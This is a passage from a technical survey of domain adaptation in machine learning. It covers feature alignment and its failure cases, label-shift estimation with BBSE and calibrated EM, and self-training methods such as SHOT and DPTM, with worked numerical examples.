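Alignment improved every average here, but it greatly reduced accuracy on some classes. On VisDA, DANN cut accuracy on cars from 59.1% to 44.3% and on plants from 81.0% to 51.9%, and MMD did about as badly on both. Classifier discrepancy improved accuracy on all 12 classes when the feature extractor took four updates per batch, but with three updates it reduced accuracy on bicycles and plants.

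Saito and colleagues also tested street scenes, with images from a computer game as the source and Cityscapes as the target. An unadapted network scored 22.2%, DANN 32.8% and classifier discrepancy 39.7%. Such gains may not carry over to real weather, since most of the methods tested on ACDC did worse than the unadapted model.

Better unadapted networks have also reduced the gains. In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared Tent with DANN-style gradient reversal, using SVHN as the source. Gradient reversal cut the error from 18.2% to 15.0% on MNIST, from 39.7% to 33.4% on MNIST-M (which blends the digits with patches of color photographs), and from 19.3% to 18.9% on USPS (a set of scanned postal digits). The unadapted network of 2020 classified 81.8% of MNIST digits correctly, more than the 73.9% that DANN had reached in 2015. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics on MNIST, without any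 source data, gave an error of 15.7%, nearly as low as with gradient reversal.

Alignment has done far better when combined with other assumptions. DIRT-T adds the clustering assumption to adversarial alignment by moving class boundaries away from dense groups of target inputs. Wang and colleagues quote an error of 0.6% for this method from SVHN to MNIST. In the harder direction, from MNIST to SVHN, its error was still 45.5%.

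### Perfect alignment with every target label wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example with a single input number x:

- Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0. The label is 0 up to −½ and 1 above it.
- Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The label is 1 below 1½ and 0 from there on.

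A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can distinguish them. The classifier that predicts 1 above ½ is then right on every source input.

It is also wrong on every target input. A feature value of 0.8 comes from the source input −0.2, with label 1, and from the target input 1.8, with label 0. Every value between 0 and 1 has opposite labels in the two domains, apart from the boundary itself. Any classifier that uses this feature is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one domain, and

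ε_S + ε_T = 1.

Reducing the source error now increases the target error by the same amount. The bound still holds, because the feature extractor has raised λ from 0 to 1.

A feature extractor that maps a target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. It also spreads the target evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, but it maps 1.8 to 0.2, where the source label is 0 as well. Both extractors give the same source loss and the same domain loss, so DANN's objective doesn't favor either one. The harmful extractor is arguably simpler, since it shifts the intervals without flipping either.

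DANN does find the right alignment in some similar problems. Ganin and colleagues tested it on two interlocking crescents of points, rotating the source by 35 degrees to make the target. DANN classified both domains perfectly. After a small rotation, most points remain closest to their own class, so small changes to the features are enough. No term in the loss ensures the right alignment, so success depends on the data and on which solution training reaches.

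Alignment can also discard information, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that the usual objectives do not penalize this. Suppose color and shape both identify cars in clear weather, the source domain, but only shape does in fog. Features that record only a crude version of color might have the same distribution in both domains and be accurate on the source, yet lack the shape information needed in fog.

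### The limit set by class proportions

In the example above, both domains have equal numbers of each class. When the class proportions differ between the domains, perfect alignment causes errors no matter how well the classes match up.

Take a diagnostic model, and let π_S and π_T be the shares of source and target patients who are ill. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "ill" for the same share q of patients in each. Its source error is at least |q − π_S|, because every surplus or missing "ill" prediction is a mistake, and its target error is at least |q − π_T|. Therefore

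ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − π_S| + |q − π_T| ≥ |π_S − π_T|.

If 50% of source patients and 10% of target patients are ill, and alignment makes the two groups look identical to the network, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "ill" for 500 of every 1,000 target patients, but only 100 are ill, so at least 400 predictions are wrong. If only the class proportions differed, a classifier that was perfect on the source would make no errors on the target without alignment.

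Partial alignment lowers the limit. If the share of inputs in any region of the feature space differs between the domains by at most δ, the two domains' errors sum to at least |π_S − π_T| − δ. To diagnose every patient correctly in both domains, the model needs features for which this share differs by at least 40 points in some region. DANN's loss penalizes correct diagnoses because a domain classifier could use them alone to identify the domain 70% of the time, by labeling ill patients "source" and healthy ones "target".

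Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound of this kind using the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their bound is looser, giving about 7 points instead of 40 in this example. They also trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

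This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that alignment caused the decline. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier. Overfitting to the source may therefore explain part of the decline that Zhao and colleagues observed.

### Repairs and what they assume

One fix is to reweight the source data before aligning, so that its class proportions match the target's. If ill source patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8, the weighted source also has 10% ill patients, and the limit falls to zero. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach. It assumes that the features have the same distribution within each class in both domains, and it needs an estimate of the target proportions, which the next section covers.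 *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also treats invariant features as insufficient when the class proportions change.

Matching the domains class by class would fix both problems if the target labels were available, but CDAN has to use predictions instead. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the source-trained classifier predicts 1 for every feature value above ½ in both domains. Features and predictions then match perfectly across the domains, so CDAN makes no correction even though every target prediction is wrong. CDAN therefore needs a classifier that already classifies most target inputs correctly. It also has the problem with class proportions, because the quantities it matches include each class's share.

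Relaxed alignment lets the proportions differ. It asks only that target features occur where source features are reasonably common:

p_T(z) ≤ (1 + b) p_S(z).

When the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 10%, the share of healthy ones grows by a factor of 1.8, so b = 0.8 is enough. When the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 50%, b has to be 4. Practitioners must choose b without knowing the target proportions, and a larger b weakens the constraint. Saito and colleagues similarly use classifier discrepancy to move target features into the region that source features occupy. They observed that the two distributions did not match completely after training. Relaxation helps when class proportions differ, but it does not prevent classes from being swapped, because the example of Zhao and colleagues satisfies the relaxed condition even with b = 0.

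*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) focuses on features that help with prediction and have the same distribution within each class in every domain. Such features are easier to find with several labeled source domains, because the user can rule out any feature whose distribution within a class changes from one source to another. The user still has to assume that features stable across the sources are also stable in the target.

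### Alignment with pretrained models

Researchers have combined alignment with pretraining from early on. Ganin and colleagues and Long and colleagues both started from networks trained on ImageNet when they tested their methods on photographs of everyday objects. Newer systems still use adversarial methods as components. For example, *IDAL* (2025) builds on CDAN's domain classifier.

Larger pretrained models leave less accuracy for adaptation to gain. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, so it needs no labeled Office-Home images. *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (You, Lu and Huang, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 80.3% on Office-Home for CLIP without adaptation. CDAN+E reached 65.8% with a smaller network, using source labels and unlabeled target images.

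You and colleagues brought CORAL to test-time adaptation, where the source data are missing. Their method, LinearTCA, uses the most confident test inputs as a substitute:

1. Run the model on the test inputs and keep the features of the k inputs with the most confident predictions.
2. Compute the mean m_C and covariance C_C of those features, and the mean m_T and covariance C_T of all the test features.
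3. Find a matrix W for which WᵀC_T W is as close as possible to C_C.
4. Replace each feature vector z with (z − m_T)W + m_C and apply the model's unchanged final layer.

The network's weights stay the same, so removing W restores the original model exactly. On CIFAR-10-C, the method added an average of 0.07 seconds to a run of about 6 seconds, while Tent added about 9 seconds. The method raised CLIP's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.8% on Office-Home and from 95.1% to 97.4% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

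The gains are much smaller when the corruption is severe or the network is weak. On ImageNet-C, LinearTCA raised average accuracy only from 24.2% to 25.6%, while EATA, a method that updates the network's weights, reached 50.6%. Using both methods gave 50.7%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, LinearTCA reached 61.0%, compared with 73.7% for recomputed batch-normalization statistics. You et al. suggest that even the inputs the network classifies most confidently may differ a lot from real source data, and that a linear transformation can't undo a complicated shift.

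When they adjusted W on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose almost linearly as the distance between the covariances fell. Their guarantee assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct and treats λ as a constant.

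## What can be done when only the mix of classes has changed?

When only the class proportions have changed, unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate the new proportions, and a simple formula then corrects the model's predictions. The network can stay as it is, and as the previous section explained, fully aligning its features would force errors.

This works because, under label shift, a fixed classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often in both domains. Its prediction depends only on the input, and the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so

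p_T(ŷ | y) = p_S(ŷ | y)

for every true class y and predicted class ŷ. Developers can measure these rates on labeled source data and count how often the classifier predicts each class on the target. The class proportions are then the only unknown.

Take the diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and suppose it flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy on held-out source data. In a new region it flags 27% of patients. If π is the share who are ill there, then

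0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27,

so π = 10%. Counting the flagged patients would give 27%, because two thirds of them are false alarms. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls this common shortcut "classify and count" and notes that it is biased under some shifts.

### Black-box shift estimation

Epidemiologists published a version of this calculation in 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, applied it to neural networks and named it black-box shift estimation, or BBSE, because it needs only the model's predictions. The unknowns are the weights w_j = p_T(j) / p_S(j), which give the factor by which each class has become more or less common. They solve

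Cw = μ,

where C_ij is the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the model labels i, and μ_i is the share of target inputs that it labels i. For the diagnostic model this gives

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₂ = 0.27
0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₂ = 0.73,

with the solution w₁ = 0.2 for ill patients and w₂ = 1.8 for healthy ones. Multiplying by the source proportions of 50% gives 10% and 90%.

The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but besides label shift, the method requires every target class to occur in the source and the confusion matrix C to be invertible. C is invertible only if each class produces its own pattern of predictions. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the underlying requirement as linear independence of the classes' input distributions. If scans of one disease looked like an even mix of scans of two others, no method could distinguish a region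 with only the first disease from one with equal numbers of the other two.

Weak classifiers give noisy estimates. In the example, sampling noise in the flagged share grows by a factor of 1/0.7 when it passes into π. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of π is about 2 percentage points. If the model flagged 60% of the ill and 50% of the healthy, the factor would be 1/0.1 and the standard error about 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with enough source data and high probability, the squared error of the weights is at most

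(A / s²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where n is the number of labeled source examples used to estimate C, m the number of target inputs, k the number of classes and A a constant. The smallest singular value of C, written s, measures how well the predictions separate the classes. It is about 0.35 for the first classifier, 0.05 for the second, and zero for one that can't distinguish two classes at all.

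Once the weights are known, Bayes' rule corrects each prediction:

p_T(j | x) = w_j p_S(j | x) / Σ_i w_i p_S(i | x).

A patient with a source score of 0.70 for illness gets 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 for ill and 1.8 × 0.30 = 0.54 for healthy. The corrected score is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.54), or about 0.21. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained the classifier with the weights. But importance weights tend to lose their effect in deep networks, so correcting the outputs is usually simpler and safer.

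### Maximum likelihood and calibration

BBSE in its basic form treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 alike, since both lead to the same predicted class. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximization, or EM, which looks for the class proportions that make the target inputs most likely:

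1. Start with the source proportions.
2. Correct every target score with the formula above, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected scores to get new proportions, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

Suppose the diagnostic model scores every flagged patient 0.82 and everyone else 0.11, which are the shares of each group who are ill in the source. EM's estimate of prevalence in the new region starts at 50%, falls to 30%, 22%, 17% and 15% in the first four rounds, and settles at 10%. EM and BBSE agree here because the two scores carry no more information than the predicted classes, but EM can do better when scores vary within a predicted class.

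Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on balanced medical data and tested them on data where 20% of cases belonged to one class. On diabetes data, EM estimated that share at 24.8%, while the confusion-matrix method (the same idea as BBSE) estimated it at 31.3%. Correcting for the new proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% with the EM estimate, 74.4% with the confusion-matrix estimate and 78.3% with the true proportions. On artificial data whose proportions had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore recommend applying a correction only if a likelihood-ratio test shows that the proportions have changed significantly.

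EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that 82% of source patients with a score of 0.82 are ill. If the diagnostic model were overconfident and gave the same two groups scores of 0.95 and 0.05, EM would estimate a prevalence of 24% instead of 10%. BBSE would still estimate 10%, because it measures the model's error rates on labeled data instead of assuming that its scores are calibrated.

Modern networks are often badly calibrated. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs z_i by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this can leave some classes with systematically high or low scores. They added a correction b_i for each class,

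p(i | x) = exp(z_i / T + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T + b_j),

and fitted T and the b_i on held-out source data. On CIFAR-10 with a severe shift and 8,000 examples from each domain, uncalibrated EM had a median squared error of 0.0080 in its weights, about nine times that of BBSE. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.0069. With the class corrections it fell to 0.0002, about a fifth of BBSE's error.

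Better weights also improved diagnosis in a test on retinal photographs, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% in the training data to 50% in the test data. EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and by 4.6 points with the class corrections. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum, a risk that Saerens and colleagues had warned about.

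*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why calibrated EM beats BBSE. It proves that EM converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated and meets BBSE's invertibility condition. With finite data, EM's error comes partly from sampling and partly from miscalibration. When the maximum-likelihood method was given only the confusion matrix, it did about as well as BBSE, so its advantage must come from the finer scores. With those scores, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift.

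Calibrated EM is therefore a good default when the model outputs probabilities and there is enough held-out source data to calibrate them. BBSE is better when only predicted classes are available or calibration is unreliable. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports a method with lower error than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across several calibration methods, although both are small, clean benchmarks.

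### Small samples

With few target inputs, the estimated weights can be worse than no correction. Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, pull them toward 1, the value that means no change. They write w = 1 + θ and choose θ to minimize

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the target and source prediction frequencies, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. They then use the weights 1 + rθ, with r between 0 and 1. Applying half the correction in the diagnostic example gives weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and the score of 0.70 becomes 0.50 instead of 0.21.

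In one MNIST experiment with 1,000 source examples, no weighting worked best when there were only a handful of target inputs, a partial correction (an intermediate r) worked best with 10 to 500, and the full correction worked best with more than 1,000. Regularization can also help when there are many classes to estimate. On CIFAR-100, with a mild shift and 10,000 examples per domain, Alexandari and colleagues found an error of 0.073 for the regularized method and 0.088 for EM, both with class-corrected calibration.

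Another option is to report a range of weights. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show what can go wrong with a single estimate. With 100 examples from each domain, they built sets of classes that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time, but the sets fell short of that rate because the calculation ignored the uncertainty in the weights. Their method starts with a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ, and keeps all nonnegative weights that satisfy

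C_low w ≤ μ_high and C_high w ≥ μ_low.

Suppose each entry of C in the diagnostic example is uncertain by 0.02 and each entry of μ by 0.03. Then w₁ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the prevalence is between 0% and 20%. Intervals computed this way are provably no wider than those of an earlier method that solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers. They were consistently shorter in tests on text, images and the driving dataset nuImages.

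### Proportions that drift over time

During an epidemic the prevalence changes from week to week, so the model must re-estimate it at every step. Using a longer window of recent patients makes the estimate less noisy but includes more outdated cases. Let V_T be the sum of the absolute step-to-step changes in every class's proportion over T steps. With one patient per step and a window of n patients, the noise is roughly 1/√n and the error from outdated cases is roughly nV_T/T. These are equal when n = (T/V_T)^(2/3), where each is roughly (V_T/T)^(1/3).

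If prevalence rises steadily from 10% to 30% over 10,000 patients, V_T is 0.4, because the ill share rises by 0.2 and the healthy share falls by 0.2. Ignoring constants, the best window is about 850 patients and the error is about 3 percentage points.

Theorists measure performance by dynamic regret, the adapting model's total loss minus the total loss of the best classifier for each step. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) estimates the current loss by weighting each class's source loss by its estimated share of the target. Its algorithm, ATLAS, runs several learners suited to different speeds of change and combines them, so the user doesn't need to know V_T. The expected regret is at most of order

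V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3),

which is T times the error in the window calculation. The average regret per step shrinks toward zero if the proportions settle down, but not if they keep changing at a constant rate. A second version uses hints about the coming shift, such as a seasonal pattern, and can improve the bound when the hints are good. *Fed-ADE* (2026), a method for many devices or institutions that keep their data separate, attains the same basic rate and describes it as the best possible in the worst case.

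*Online Label Shift* (2023) smooths noisy estimates of class proportions with a regression algorithm that finds periods of slow change. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the network's features, and its regret bound improves if the new features lower the loss. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts EM to streams, so that the computation per update depends on the number of classes, not the number of stored inputs. A later section covers streams that present one class at a time, which are harder for methods that update the network's weights.

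### When the classes themselves look different

Small changes in how a class looks can cause large errors in these estimates. Suppose the new region has 10% prevalence but uses a different scanner, which raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 30%. The model then flags 9% + 27% = 36% of patients, and BBSE estimates a prevalence of 23%.

Real shifts often change both the mix of classes and the inputs within each class. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that a small violation of the label shift assumption adds at most 2(1 + r)d to their bound on the extra loss, where d measures how much the inputs within each class have changed. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as d grows, but d is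 unknown without target labels. According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), most methods for estimating class proportions have been tested under label shift, with much less attention to other shifts.

The reweighted alignment in the previous section relies on a weaker assumption, generalized label shift, under which only some features z = g(x) have to keep their distribution within each class:

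p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y).

Handwritten digits from two sources, for example, may differ in color and background but have similar outlines. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* points out that a perfect classifier's output always satisfies this condition, even when the class proportions differ. Suitable features therefore exist whenever a perfect classifier does, but finding them without target labels is as hard as the alignment problem in the previous section.

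RLSbench tests 13 adaptation methods when both the mix of classes and the data within each class change. It combines 14 datasets of images, text and tables into 560 pairs of source and target data. The differences within classes come from existing benchmarks, such as photographs and sketches or scans from different hospitals. The researchers resampled the target data to change its class proportions by varying amounts. They used held-out source data, not target labels, to decide when to stop training.

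Most methods beat the unadapted model when class proportions changed little or not at all, but fell below it when the change was severe. These included self-training, recomputed batch-normalization statistics, Tent and DANN-style alignment. On images, the only exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method. Even methods designed for the combined problem, such as importance-weighted versions of DANN and CDAN, often did worse than the unadapted model under severe shifts.

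Two corrections helped nearly every method:

1. During training, sample equal numbers from each class. The source labels allow this directly, and pseudo-labels stand in for the missing target labels.
2. After training, estimate the target proportions with a label-shift method and correct the classifier's outputs.

The two corrections together often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. On images under the most severe shift, two of the methods that need the least compute, recomputing normalization statistics and Tent, often beat all others when used with both corrections. No method was best everywhere, and for text the best overall choice was the unadapted model with corrected outputs.

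The label-shift estimators helped here even though their assumption was false. Adaptation probably makes each class look more alike across domains, and on images and tables the estimates were more accurate with adapted classifiers than with unadapted ones. How well the estimators worked still depended on how the classes had changed, and no general theory predicts this.

### Can anyone test the assumption?

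Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift but can't prove it. BBSE's equations are little help in testing it, because with two classes they have a solution for almost any result. In the diagnostic example, any flagged share between 20% and 90% gives a prevalence between 0% and 100%. A share of 15% would give a prevalence of −7%, which suggests sampling noise or a failed assumption. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, which can hide this problem unless users check the raw estimates first.

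A stronger check uses more than the predicted class. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated w and comparing their features with those of the target inputs, using MMD, the kernel distance from the previous section. If only the class proportions have changed, the two feature distributions should match to within sampling error. If 5% of patients score above 0.9 in the weighted source data, but 12% do in a large target sample, something else has changed too.

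Passing the check is weaker evidence, because it uses no target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the aligned source and target features match perfectly, yet every target prediction is wrong.

A few target labels can remove much of the uncertainty. If the 10% estimate is right, a third of the flagged patients in the new region are ill, compared with 82% in the source. Testing 50 randomly chosen flagged patients would estimate that share with a standard error of about 7 points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish the two cases. When outcomes arrive one by one, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a test that users can check after each new label without raising the overall risk of a false confirmation. The test can confirm that a proposed correction fits the outcomes, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

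## How can a model learn from its own predictions?

A model can learn from its own predictions when most of them are right and its mistakes lie among similar inputs that it labels correctly. Label-shift corrections leave the network unchanged, so they can't help much if fog changes how a car looks. Self-training changes the network, in a loop:

1. Run the current model on the unlabeled target inputs.
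2. Keep some or all of the predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train the model on the inputs with those labels.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The old model already fits its own pseudo-labels, so any improvement has to come from a constraint on the new model. Suppose 100 foggy photographs of buses form a tight cluster, and the old model labels 80 of them "bus" and 20 "truck", with the mistakes scattered throughout the cluster. If the new model has to give similar images the same label, it fits the pseudo-labels best by labeling every image "bus", and accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. If the old model had labeled 60 images "truck", the same training would reduce accuracy from 40% to zero. Later rounds of training would not undo this, because every pseudo-label would then be "truck".

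Mistakes also persist if the mislabeled examples look different from the correctly labeled ones. If the 20 mislabeled buses are all night scenes that look nothing like the other 80, the new model can fit the wrong pseudo-labels without conflicting with the correct ones. Majority-vote learning in language models, which a later section covers, has a similar weakness.

### A guarantee for clustered classes

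Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They call two inputs neighbors if small changes, such as cropping or slight noise, can make them identical. A class i has the expansion property, with factor c, if every sufficiently small set V of its inputs satisfies

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P_i(V), 1).

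P_i(V) is the share of the class that lies in V, and N(V) is V together with all its neighbors. A class can satisfy this condition if it forms one connected cluster, but not if it contains an isolated group, like the night buses, because that group has no neighbors outside itself.

The theorem also needs the classes to be well separated. Let μ be the share of inputs whose true class could change under the same small changes. The first model must mislabel less than a third of every class, and c must be above 3 for sets up to the size of the largest mislabeled share. (If that share is ā, the theorem also caps c at 1/ā.) The new classifier minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency on slightly changed inputs. Its error is then at most

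2/(c − 1) · (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

If c = 6, μ = 0.5% and 15% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, the bound is 6% + 1.2% = 7.2%. When c is close to 3, the first factor is close to 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

To see why this works, suppose μ is zero and the new classifier repeats the old mistakes on 5% of a class. With c = 6, this 5% and its neighbors make up at least 30% of the class. Only 15% of the class has wrong pseudo-labels, so neighbors with correct pseudo-labels make up at least 15% of the class. A classifier that gives neighbors the same label would have to mislabel all of these neighbors to keep the 5% wrong, so correcting the 5% fits the pseudo-labels better.

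The conditions are hard to check. Counting wrong pseudo-labels requires target labels, and expansion is a property of the whole distribution that can't be measured on a finite training set, where images are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbors for typical misclassified images. In their theory, strong data augmentation gives each image more neighbors, which may explain why it helps self-training.

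Without such conditions, self-training can make a classifier worse even when the data distribution has not shifted. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) constructs a case in which one round of self-training on the original domain doubles the classifier's loss.

### Filtering and averaging

Most methods try to improve the pseudo-labels before training on them. The simplest way is to keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 images, and 475 of its 500 predictions above 90% confidence are correct. Keeping only those 500 raises the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 70% to 95%. But it also discards 225 correct labels, probably for the harder images that are most useful for training, and keeps 25 wrong ones.

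A single threshold also favors easy classes. If 9,000 of 10,000 "road" predictions pass but only 20 of 200 "bicycle" predictions do, the next model learns almost nothing about bicycles. Class balancing instead keeps, say, the most confident half of the predictions for each class, which gives 5,000 road labels and 100 bicycle labels. However, more of the bicycle labels will be wrong.

A model can also learn from classes that an image probably doesn't belong to. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes methods that pick a random class other than the predicted one and train the model to give it a low probability. With 65 classes, the chance of picking the true class is only 1 in 64 even when the prediction is wrong. However, each of these labels carries little information.

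Teacher-student training makes the pseudo-labels more stable. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and after each step the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's:

θ_teacher ← m · θ_teacher + (1 − m) · θ_student.

With m = 0.999, a single bad update to the student moves the teacher a thousandth as much. If the student moves and stays there, the teacher covers half the distance in about 700 steps. Averaging therefore smooths out brief errors, but the teacher eventually picks up persistent ones. This matters for CoTTA, a method for data streams that change over time, which a later section covers.

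### Adapting without the source data

Self-training suits source-free adaptation because it needs only a model and target inputs. The standard method is SHOT, short for source hypothesis transfer, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* SHOT splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier layer. It freezes the classifier, which retains some information about where the source classes lay in feature space, and trains the feature extractor to make the target features fit it. The loss is

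L = (average of H(p(x))) − H(p̄) + β · (average of −log p_ŷ(x)),

where H is prediction entropy, p(x) is the prediction for input x, p̄ is the average prediction over the target inputs, and ŷ is a pseudo-label. The first term makes each prediction confident. The second spreads the predictions over the classes. Together they maximize the mutual information between inputs and predicted classes, so the approach is called information maximization.

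The spreading term rules out an easy but useless solution. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, a network that classifies every image as a chair with complete certainty has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Its average prediction also has zero entropy, so the first two terms sum to zero. A network that makes equally confident predictions but spreads them evenly over the classes scores −log 65, or about −4.2, which is much lower and therefore better.

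Liang, Hu and Feng measured what each part contributes:

| Training loss | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted model) | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy alone | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and spreading | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, spreading and pseudo-labels | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Entropy minimization alone left the network worse than the unadapted model on Office-Home, and adding the spreading term raised accuracy by 15 points.

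Rewarding a model for spreading its predictions across classes causes trouble when the true classes are unbalanced. If 10% of patients in a region are ill, a perfect and fully confident diagnostic model has an average prediction of (0.1, 0.9), with an entropy of 0.33. Calling half the patients ill would raise the entropy to 0.69 and lower the loss. In a test where the target had only 25 of the 65 source classes, removing this reward and ignoring nearly empty classes raised accuracy from 62.8% to 79.3%. To make this change, a user would need to know that classes were missing.

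The pseudo-labels address a different problem. Suppose an image belongs to the second of five classes, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Minimizing entropy tends to push it toward the first class. SHOT instead compares its features with those of other target images:

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that class. This gives the class center.
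2. Label each image with the class whose center is nearest, measured by the angle between the feature vectors.
3. Recompute the centers from these labels and assign the labels again.

SHOT repeats this labeling after every pass through the data. An image can get the right label even when the network's top guess is wrong, if its features are similar to those of other images in its true class. According to Liang and colleagues, later methods use several centers for each class or average the predictions of an image's nearest neighbors.

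SHOT reached 71.8% on Office-Home, compared with 65.8% for CDAN+E, which used the source data during adaptation. But SHOT started from a better network. Its unadapted model scored 60.2%, compared with 46.1% for CDAN+E's, partly because the source model was built and trained differently. Adaptation therefore added 11.6 points for SHOT and 19.7 for CDAN+E.

On VisDA, SHOT improved accuracy on some classes that the unadapted model almost always got wrong, from 6.3% to 94.9% on knives and from 8.0% to 58.2% on trucks. The theorem of Wei and colleagues does not cover these cases, because the unadapted model mislabeled far more than a third of each class. Their conditions are therefore sufficient for self-training to help, but not necessary. SHOT reduced accuracy on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%, and DANN-style alignment also reduced it.

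### Redrawing the uncertain images

Newer source-free methods use image generators. Earlier ones mostly generated substitutes for the missing source data, which leaves a gap between the generated images and the target. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPTM, which instead generates labeled images in the style of the target. DPTM keeps the pseudo-label of any image whose prediction entropy is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.9%. It assigns classes to the remaining images evenly, regardless of what they show. Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, then redraws each one as its assigned class.

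If the model is uncertain about a clip-art picture of a lamp, the generator might redraw it as a clip-art alarm clock. The generator keeps the broad areas of color and brightness, which carry much of the domain's style, and replaces the finer detail that identifies the object. If the redrawing succeeds, the assigned label is correct because the generator drew the image to match it. The model trains on the redrawn images together with those it classified confidently. The process repeats ten times, with fewer images to redraw as the model becomes more confident.

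On Office-Home, accuracy rose from 62.2% without adaptation to 72.3% after one round and 91.2% after ten. SHOT scored 71.9% in the same comparison, and ProDe, the best of the earlier methods, scored 81.1%. Much of the gain probably comes from Stable Diffusion's training on captioned images, which taught it what objects such as alarm clocks look like in many styles. CLIP, also trained on captioned images, reached 80.3% without adaptation.

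DPTM is also sensitive to its entropy threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.01, it reached only 80.7%, slightly below ProDe. A user without target labels can't directly measure which threshold is better.

### Many small steps

If the domain changes gradually, a model can self-train on each stage in turn, while its predictions are still mostly right. Suppose class A fills a disc of radius 0.5 around (−2, 0) and class B fills a disc of the same size around (2, 0). The source classifier predicts B to the right of the vertical axis. The target data is the source data rotated 120 degrees counterclockwise, which puts B around (−1, 1.7) and A around (1, −1.7).

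Direct self-training fails completely. All of B now lies to the left of the axis and all of A to the right, so every pseudo-label is wrong. Retraining produces a boundary that cleanly separates the discs but reverses their labels, and further rounds give the same result.

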